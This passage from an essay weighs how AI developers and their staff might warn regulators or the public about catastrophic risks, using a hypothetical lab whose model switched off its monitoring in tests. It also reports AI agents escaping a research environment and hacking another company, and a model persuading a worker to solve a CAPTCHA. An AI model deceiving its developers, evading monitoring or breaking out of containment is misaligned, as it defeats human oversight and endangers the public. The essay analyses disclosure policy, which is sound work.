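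When someone at OpenAI escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If Larkfield's engineer escalated a concern under a similar policy, a conscientious compliance officer would notice that the panel had never received the test results and would send them on. But if the panel had seen the results and voted to stay silent, the officer could close the case, however mistaken the vote was. AIWI found no way for an OpenAI employee to appeal.

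Staff also have to trust the channel enough to use it. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their company's procedures. One expected to face subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using them. AIWI also cites research in which more than 90% of retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That share may be high because most whistleblowers start inside the company, rather than because internal reporting is riskier. About three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme in 2021 had also reported internally first.

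A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to judge these cases. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. One of them had been a point of contact for independent evaluators investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. Another said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny going beyond what their jobs required.

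Koch leads AIWI and is not a neutral source, and OpenAI has not published evidence for its account. Either way, the dispute involves contacts that OpenAI's policy does not clearly cover. OpenAI promises in the policy to protect reports to government bodies, but the 2024 letter also called for staff to be able to approach independent experts.

### From a right to a duty

Even a perfect policy would only make it safe for the engineer to speak. She does not quite meet De George's conditions for being permitted to go public, because she has not yet raised her concern with the board. The danger is months away, so she has time to do that first. If the board does nothing, she may then go public.

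For speaking out to be a duty, De George also requires convincing evidence and a good chance of preventing the harm without too great a sacrifice. These conditions are much harder for her to meet. Her evidence is a set of test logs that few outsiders could interpret and that she may not be allowed to copy. She has no idea whether a newspaper story would stop the training run, and it would probably end her career at Larkfield. De George would therefore think her brave if she spoke but would not blame her for keeping quiet.

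The philosopher Michael Davis objected in 1996 that conditions like these fit real whistleblowers badly. Whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking out and often prevent nothing, so under these conditions hardly any of them would have had a duty to speak. Some also speak too late to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, testified about that decision after the shuttle broke apart, killing its seven astronauts. His testimony could not save them, yet many people would say he ought to have given it.

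Davis thought the duty comes from complicity, a person's own part in a wrong. On his account, people must reveal what they learned through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily if they believe that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. These beliefs must be justified and true. The duty holds even if they do not expect to stop the wrong, and even if speaking would harm them greatly. They can tell the public or a suitable representative of it, which might include a regulator.

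Davis would probably say Larkfield's engineer has a duty to warn. Her company is hiding evidence of a grave danger from the people it appointed to judge that danger, and her tests help the company look careful. Resigning might not be enough, because Larkfield could keep citing her earlier work.

By contrast, a contractor who repairs Larkfield's printers and finds a clear summary of the results in a paper tray may have a stronger duty under De George's account than under Davis's. Davis's account gives him little or no duty to reveal the summary, because he has done almost nothing to help build or test the model. But De George's reasoning suggests that he must reveal it, once he has tried telling Larkfield, if it would convince an impartial observer and he could stop the training run by telling someone without much harm to himself.

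Davis's approach works best when a company is concealing something. If Larkfield had shown the panel everything and two of its three members had honestly judged that the risk was below the threshold, the engineer might think they were mistaken without thinking they had acted wrongly. She would then have to decide whether carrying on with a 20% chance of losing control is a serious moral wrong, even when the people in charge sincerely put the chance at 5%. A theory of complicity does not settle that question, which is about how much risk is acceptable.

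### Speaking before there is an emergency

Few people may believe an engineer who says nothing for years and then warns of a catastrophe. Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that staff should speak much earlier. Many people join AI companies to make them safer while privately believing that the AI race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. On this view, those who would prefer an internationally agreed ban should say so publicly.

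The argument is that politicians and rival companies will find it harder to agree on a halt if they cannot tell how many insiders would support one. Bagiński and Buteau also worry that working inside a company gradually changes people, and that silent safety researchers give cover to colleagues who are mostly there for the job. They do not insist that anyone resign, since a researcher could support a halt for everyone and still want her own company to win until one happens. But they want the wider safety community to praise those who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who do not.

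Such a statement gives an opinion about the industry and reveals nothing confidential, so it is not a public alarm. Several employees replied with statements of this kind. A researcher working on the capabilities of Anthropic's models wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2024 letter, declined. He doubted that a ban was politically feasible, and he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. He worried that senior managers would start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He was not very worried that companies would fire people for their opinions, which could turn them into martyrs. He preferred to argue inside the company, for example with a widely shared memo.

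Nanda also said that large companies tend to let staff give interviews if they trust them not to produce damaging headlines, and that communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. An employee who says something too alarming may lose permission to give interviews, and could be fired for continuing without it. Nanda thought listeners should assume that a company's employee speaking to a large audience is not being completely frank.

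Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that policymakers do not make that allowance, but see calm experts and conclude that the experts have things under control. He thought a dozen respected people in one company could already change what their colleagues felt able to say, and that a researcher who must hide such views to keep the job should consider leaving and explaining why. A former OpenAI researcher said he had felt a vague fear of speaking while he worked there, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete to justify it.

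Nanda's argument is fairly strong for someone who actually influences decisions. Saunders recalls that when OpenAI was drafting its framework for dangerous models, he and several others argued for a commitment not to release models at the two highest risk levels unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted the commitment, but many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion later left, so their influence was not a lasting safeguard. Caution in public can also weaken later warnings, because if audiences learn to discount what company researchers say, they may discount a real alarm from the same people.

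### One person's judgement

Saunders later wrote down principles for people caught up in a race to build dangerous technology. He had imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, wondering when he should have resigned or protested. Several principles concern the race itself. People should have a way out of it, keep accurate information about how close rivals are, ask how bad it would be if those rivals won, and seriously try the alternatives. Two others apply to any risky decision. People should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for it, and not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.

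Saunders aimed these principles mainly at companies, and they count heavily against executives who risk other people's lives on their own authority. They also raise a problem for an engineer acting alone. She has seen the failed tests, but she may not know about the extra containment the security team has since built, or what officials have told the chief executive in confidence. A mistaken alarm could also do harm, and nobody authorised her to take that risk.

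The danger of a mistake grows with the number of people who could make it. Nick Bostrom and two fellow philosophers called this the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the most alarmed member decides for the whole group, even if everyone else has judged the evidence correctly. Suppose 20 people at Larkfield have seen the test results, and the next model is safe. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go public. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a false alarm.

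One remedy is for people to speak only if several of them agree. The table shows the chance that the public hears an alarm if any one of the 20 people can raise it, and if at least three must independently decide to speak.

| Situation | One person is enough | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe, and each person has a 5% chance of deciding to speak by mistake | 64% | 8% |
| The model is dangerous, and each has a 30% chance of seeing this and deciding to speak | Over 99% | 96% |
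| The model is dangerous, but fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 3% | 46% | 2% |

Requiring three staff members to sign a warning removes most false alarms and loses few real ones when staff feel safe to speak, but it silences nearly everyone when they are afraid. The case for asking the engineer to find allies therefore depends on the protections that the 2024 letter demanded. The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, so three signatures add little if one faulty test has misled the whole team.

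She could also seek a second opinion outside the company. AIWI runs a service that lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert who has not seen the logs could still tell her whether she has missed an innocent explanation for the kind of failure she found, though not whether Larkfield's model will escape.

### What leavers give up

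Some staff speak only after they resign, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. They can then no longer be dismissed, but they also lose access to new evidence. At the pace of progress Anthropic estimates, today's models can manage tasks eight times as long as those the models could manage when someone left a year ago. The company can reply, perhaps correctly, that it has since fixed the problem they describe.

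The colleagues who remain may also lose influence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, which hired idealistic people to build safeguards and then gradually cut their funding. When some of those people protested in public, the companies reorganised their teams.

Of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter under their own names, six had already left the companies they were writing about. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI, and who presumably had its most recent evidence, all signed anonymously. Larkfield's engineer might be able to keep her job and her access if she took the test results quietly to a regulator instead.

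## The view that warnings should go to governments and not the public

The third camp wants anyone with evidence of a coming catastrophe to take it to the government in confidence and let officials decide what the public hears, because officials can do much more with the evidence. A regulator with the engineer's test logs could examine the model, order Larkfield to stop training the next one and demand the same of its rivals. Someone who read about the logs in a newspaper could do little except write to a politician.

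Sam Altman took this position on one danger in December 2026, after AI models had found weaknesses in encryption. He told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and "who sees what when", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Altman called encryption something of a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. Others who hold this view would treat most catastrophic risks the same way.

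### Why tell only officials

One attraction of a confidential warning is that government experts can check it. Larkfield can hardly give the public its model to prove that the model evades monitoring, but it could let a few of these experts repeat the tests. In the United States, they would probably come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangers.

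If the experts find a mistake in the tests, Larkfield has not frightened the public and can admit the error without much embarrassment. People should also be willing to warn officials earlier than they would warn the public. A chief executive who would never hold a press conference about a 5% chance of disaster might well phone an official about it.

Secrecy also gives officials time to work out a response before people demand one. People who hear that a catastrophe may be near, but not what to do about it, may empty their bank accounts or buy up food, neither of which would stop a training run.

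The remaining argument is that a public warning can help the people who pose the threat. In a 2011 paper, Nick Bostrom called this an information hazard, a risk that arises because spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Correcting the facts can counter a false rumour, but it does not help when the harmful information is true.

Bostrom distinguished several kinds of information hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details, because someone who learns that a weapon is possible has a reason to look for a way to build it. Drawing attention to a danger can also do harm. An attacker with a hundred possible methods to try would learn a lot from seeing which one worries the experts.

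Larkfield's logs show how a model switched off its monitoring, and somebody could use them to help another model do the same. Saying only that the next model may escape would help an attacker much less, although a foreign intelligence service might learn from it which model is worth stealing. Information hazards therefore give Larkfield a strong reason to keep these details secret, but a weaker reason to hide the danger. Encryption is a harder case, because attackers know where to look once they learn even that a particular method is weak.

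### How software researchers do it

People who find flaws in software have faced this problem for decades, and many now practise coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells only the company that makes the software, and sets a date for publishing the flaw. The company writes a fix and sends it to users, and the researcher then publishes the details so that others can learn from them. If the date passes without a fix, the researcher normally publishes anyway.

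The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that passes reports of flaws to software makers, normally gives them 45 days before it makes a flaw public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Both set deadlines because a software maker may otherwise do nothing, since fixing a flaw costs money and a flaw that no customer knows about costs the maker very little.

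Dan Kaminsky's discovery in 2008 shows that secrecy can work well but is fragile. He found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to the right website. He and the main software makers kept it secret for months and released their fixes together in July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details until he presented them in August, but within two weeks they had worked out the flaw and published it. The secrecy lasted long enough for the makers to write the fixes, but not for everyone to install them.

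*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a similar process for AI. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software. Under the proposal, anyone who found evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, and some reports could be compulsory. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, who would analyse them and respond. The aim is to give the government, AI developers and others as much time as possible before the capability does harm.

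This would suit a model that can design a pathogen, since defenders could start work on vaccines and screening DNA orders. It suits Larkfield less well because, while a software maker can usually fix its own product, no defender has a fix for a model that escapes human control. The best response may be for three companies to stop training, and only a government could order all three to do so.

### The channels that exist

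Larkfield could reach officials through existing channels provided by California's SB 53 (a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026), the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order of June 2026.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
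| SB 53, risks from internal use | Those developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days for the first report |
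| June 2026 executive order | Developers that choose to take part | The US government | Before a model's release |

Larkfield's finding fits none of these well. SB 53 treats a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Larkfield's model misbehaved in tests, and lawyers could disagree about whether the team designed those tests to provoke the misbehaviour. The quarterly summaries cover models a company uses internally, which might include the model Larkfield has tested but not the one it is still training.

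The European definition of a serious incident mostly requires that harm has already happened, such as a death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. If a model copied itself out of Larkfield's servers, the code of practice would require a report within five days, but that would be too late to prevent the escape.

The American review happens before release, but a model can escape before anyone releases it. The review is also voluntary, although a government request can be hard to refuse. In the same month as the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. By December, according to VandeHei, the administration had rejected or pulled back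 several models, and the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime.

If he is right, officials are more willing to act on private information than their public record suggests, and the public would find it hard to tell whether they were acting at all. California's channel for incident reports is also mostly closed to the public. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and the first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027.

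### The encryption warnings of late 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic still published what its models found about encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks and stated that neither affected any system in use. Over the following months, the companies made discoveries that did affect systems in use and told the government first.

VandeHei reports that talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China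 could steal the work.

VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had then paused. But The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to Reuters' sources, all three had, with Anthropic holding off since October and Google since November.

The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The agency cited the companies' private disclosures as one reason. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Cloudflare, backed the guidance. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the matter was "a big deal" but that he could not give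 all the details yet.

The announcement alarmed many people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. An American official told people they did not need to hoard food. The alarm grew because many people confused the secret findings with separate research Anthropic had published two days earlier, on an attack on the mathematics behind the newer encryption. Independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical.

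On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and both companies planned to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They did not mention a pause. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, welcomed the cooperation and reminded the companies of their commitments in a White House accord.

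The third camp can fairly claim this episode as a success. Companies warned officials who understood the problem, and those officials issued instructions that people could follow sooner than the companies had expected. The panic began only when the warning became public. Critics can reply that people panicked because they heard so little, and both explanations are probably partly right.

Encryption was also an unusually favourable case for private warnings. The weaknesses threatened the government's own secrets, the agency that was warned employs many mathematicians, and a replacement already existed. If Larkfield's team warned the same officials, it would have no safer standard to recommend, and the remedy would be to stop three companies from building their most valuable products.

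### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports part of what the government did. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Defenders may need time to understand the discovery and respond. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself, which she distinguishes from caution about publishing.

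Goldwasser's main reason is that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If fewer people try, weaknesses remain but defenders do not hear about them. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but these arguments are familiar in her field.

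The companies cited her in their statement, which is a little awkward if they had paused their research at the NSA's request. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that a pause by American companies would do nothing to stop a foreign company, according to *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. The summary also mentions an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a pause of nearly two months could use up most of the lead in this field.

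Goldwasser's distinction is harder to apply to Larkfield. Studying a weak encryption method does not make it weaker, but training a larger model may create the danger Larkfield fears. Larkfield could follow her advice by continuing to study its current model but not training the next one. If a government halted both, it would stop the work most likely to show whether the next model can be controlled.

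### When the official does nothing

The third camp's plan depends on the official who receives the warning. Suppose the official Larkfield warns is busy, unconvinced or about to change jobs, and does not act. Larkfield has then done what the camp asked, but the training runs continue and almost nobody knows about the warning.

Waiting can do harm even when officials do act. In its December announcement, the NSA noted that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. They may therefore one day be able to read some of what people sent between the summer and December, and a bank that had known in July could have begun changing its systems. But an announcement in July would also have given attackers an earlier start, so it is hard to know whether the months of silence did more harm than good.

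Officials may also have their own reasons to keep a danger secret. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, and it can use a weakness that nobody else knows about. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew of the flaws. He offers no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer. But he argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy, and that it probably does not cover mathematical attacks. The officials Larkfield warned could have a similar conflict of interest if they wanted its next model for the armed forces, or feared that a halt would let China catch up.

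A government order to stay silent would be worse than government inaction. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know about the encryption findings have sworn to keep them secret, and any who speak risk losing access to information about the biggest event in their field. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to demand to see any significant finding first. Some non-American cryptographers could then lose access to their own results.

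Larkfield might accept security clearances for its safety team so that government experts could examine the model in secret. If the government then did nothing, the team might no longer be free to tell anyone else.

Such orders do not always last. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A danger only months away could arrive before such an order ended.

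### Adding a deadline

Larkfield could set a deadline, as software researchers do. It would send the government its evidence, a specific request and the date on which it will go public if nobody has acted. Officials could then keep the warning private by acting before that date.

Suppose Larkfield promised two years ago to give officials six weeks to act before it warned the public. If the government orders the halt Larkfield asks for, Larkfield does not warn the public, though people may later read a calm account of what happened. If officials want more time, Larkfield can grant it in exchange for a step it can verify, such as an order for one rival to stop. If officials do nothing, Larkfield warns the public.

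The encryption episode suggests setting a separate rule for publishing details. Replacing the world's encryption will take years, so publishing the methods after 90 days would have been reckless, but people could start replacing it as soon as they knew a weakness existed. Larkfield could likewise reveal the danger after six weeks and withhold its test logs, perhaps permanently, for as long as they could help anyone build or free a dangerous model.

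The company would need to settle the date before it signed any secrecy agreement, and someone outside the company should know the date. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw itself. A similar notice from Larkfield would make the deadline hard to abandon quietly, but announcing that it had sent the government an urgent warning would probably set off the same guessing as in December. Telling a few legislators from different parties would be less dramatic, although one of them might leak it.

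If the deadline for a government to act is too short, the company could go public while a conscientious official still needs another two weeks to repeat the tests. The wait, six weeks for example, also gives a hostile government time to seek a court order against publication. A company that expects a court order, or thinks the danger is only weeks away, has a reason to skip the private stage and warn the public immediately.

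With a deadline, the third camp's proposal becomes very similar to the first camp's, but the two camps still disagree about who may move the date. Altman would leave that decision to the government, at least for encryption. That is reasonable when officials are competent and already working on the problem, but it gives Larkfield no way to warn anyone if the officials are the reason nothing is happening.

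## The view that developers' warnings are hype or a bid for favourable rules

The fourth camp doubts that a warning from Larkfield would be worth hearing. The first three assume it would be, though they disagree about whom Larkfield should warn. If Larkfield's chief executive called a press conference to say that its next model might escape, people in the fourth camp would ask whether she was promoting the model or seeking rules that favour the company.

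Critics who hold this view make three claims, which often appear together: that warnings advertise a product's power, that they invite rules only large firms can meet, and that outsiders cannot check the warnings and so have no reason to act on them. Any of these could be true without the others. A company might believe a warning that also wins it customers, and a rule that hurts small rivals might still be a good rule.

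### Warnings as advertising

Warnings about a model's dangers can advertise its abilities, because a model that could take over the internet sounds as if it could easily manage a company's accounts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that companies may make their models sound scarier than they are in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and failures, because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI reported that the model had persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, but left out the prompts and interventions with which people had helped the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later repeated the story in nearly the same form.

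Warnings have not ruined Anthropic, the company best known for them, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a Bloomberg report that by August its annual revenue was running at $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. But the same report attributed the growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools, which customers may have bought despite the warnings, so these figures don't show whether the warnings helped sales.

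Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, doubts that telling companies a product is dangerous is a good way to sell it. In remarks quoted by gentic.news, he said that large organisations were taking Anthropic's Mythos model seriously, although their experts "would rather not be worried about a new cybersecurity risk".

The charge that warnings are advertising is weaker against warnings about control than against warnings about capability. A developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's skill. Larkfield would be saying that its model switches off its monitoring, which would alarm a company that was planning to give the model its passwords.

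### Rules that only large firms can meet

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation to protect itself rather than the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

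Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made the case in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Amodei had proposed in June that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Miller compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of cheap generic drugs. He wrote that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size "are barriers to entry", and argued that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complicated compliance programme. He also expected the rules to suppress open models, which anyone can download and run, so that businesses would have to rent access from a company such as Anthropic.

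Critics with different politics make this charge. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who long worked at Meta, says that regulating research and development creates "regulatory capture by big tech", according to the CFA Institute (2026), though he does want rules for uses of AI that may affect people's rights. From the left, Kate Aronoff wrote in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* that Amodei, like all chief executives, wants "to write his own rules". On the right, The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked in December who would benefit most from his proposals.

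Amodei answered in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. In a post on X, he denied that the only choice is between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can also spread power, as courts do when they protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited California's SB 53, which he said exempts companies below a certain size, and a federal testing process that would be stricter for the most advanced models.

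Sacks disagreed, calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that waiting for approval would handicap American companies against Chinese ones, and argued that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, but conceded that large chains probably find it easier to comply.

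Amodei answers the objection about start-ups well. His June proposal would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power, and Miller's ten-person company is very unlikely to train one. His answer about open models is less complete. A start-up that relies on another developer's free large model would lose out if the government blocked that model's release, even if no rule applied to the start-up itself. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the model is, so judging the charge of regulatory capture requires deciding whether the warning is true.

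### Claims that outsiders cannot check

In November 2025 Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation in response. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into restricting open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Most readers could not tell who was right, because Anthropic held the best evidence.

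People also cannot judge such warnings from their own experience. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory. Someone whose chatbot has just got a restaurant booking wrong may find it hard to believe that an unreleased model is about to escape.

Anthropic's main answer is the embedded evaluators it committed to in September 2026. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the government requires bank supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will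 probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

Karpf and Amodei disagree less than this suggests, since Amodei also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. But until governments require them, a company that invited evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave.

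Being unable to check a warning is not enough reason for the public to ignore it. An airline that receives a bomb threat usually cannot tell whether it is genuine, but it still searches the plane. If Larkfield says its next model may escape, the sensible first response is to send in inspectors who do not work for Larkfield. The inspectors could also find that the warning was a sales pitch.

### Resilience and institutional reform

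Some critics of the industry's predictions take AI very seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal" technology in the way that electricity and the internet are, even though both changed the world. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) developed this view into a position between two others.

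One of those is the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and transform society by itself. Kapoor and his co-authors attribute it to many AI chief executives and also to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The other is the belief that existing professions and institutions are fixed and the technology will fit around them. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and will determine how quickly AI affects society. They want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm from AI. They call this resilience the most neglected defence.

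They do not discuss public alarms, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, an alarm meant only to stop Larkfield's training run would leave most of the protective work undone. A more useful warning would also include advice for banks, hospitals and network operators on what to protect. They would probably prefer to learn of the danger from independent tests. They plan regular trials of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warnings about recursive self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that the agents produced.

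That result is weak evidence about Larkfield's model, which could evade its monitoring without being able to write a publishable paper. A bigger problem is that if institutions change as slowly as Kapoor and his colleagues believe, hospitals and banks will not become much more resilient in the few months before Larkfield's next model is finished. There is strong reason to start building resilience now, but doing so cannot replace stopping a training run when the danger is that close.

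### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. It can be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a friend tells you that a restaurant is closed. It is much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A costly signal is an action that would be worthwhile for someone who believed the statement but usually not for someone who didn't.

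If ten of 100 companies like Larkfield believe that their next model may escape, and warnings are good for business, all 100 will issue a warning. A listener who hears one of these warnings should still think there is a 10% chance that the company believes it, so the warning carries no information about the company's belief.

Now suppose that any company that gives a warning must also stop its most valuable training run. Eight of the ten worried companies warn and stop. So do two of the other 90, perhaps because their runs were going badly anyway. Eight of the ten companies that warn are sincere, so the listener should put the chance that a warning is sincere at 80%.

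A company that gives up a fortune to issue a warning probably believes it, so the warning is less likely to be hype. But the company could be acting on a faulty test, so inspectors would still need to check the claim.

### What developers have given up

By this standard, much of what developers have said required little sacrifice. Karpf complains that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does, which would cost it little. Any one company also gives up fairly little by calling for everyone to slow down. In August Amodei wrote that pacing the most advanced models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps their challengers. A month later he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements could be true if the leading companies kept their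 positions relative to each other while smaller ones caught up. But a company that slows down only when its main rivals do gives up much less than one that slows down alone.

Some actions have cost developers more. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said that Anthropic had forgone significant short-term revenue by restricting sales to companies controlled by China. This is good evidence that Anthropic worries about China, but weak evidence that it worries about losing control of its models. Its pause in releasing new advanced models in November is more relevant. OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in August. The halt was expensive, but OpenAI had reason to stop and fix a security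 hole of that size whatever it thought about catastrophe.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Delaying the share sale would not in itself have made any model safer, and the money raised could pay for safety research. But critics would have found a delay persuasive, because it would have been expensive for someone who was only pretending to worry.

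### Speakers with less to gain

Staff who resign are harder to accuse of lobbying for their employer. Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton had left Anthropic when they gave their warnings, and Daniel Kokotajlo had been willing to give up his OpenAI equity. A rule that hurt Anthropic's competitors would do little for a former employee who held no shares. People who resign can still gain attention or a new career from a warning, but most could probably have earned more by staying quiet. By contrast, when Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic against Sacks as "one of the good guys", Fortune (2025) noted that his venture capital firm had invested in the company.

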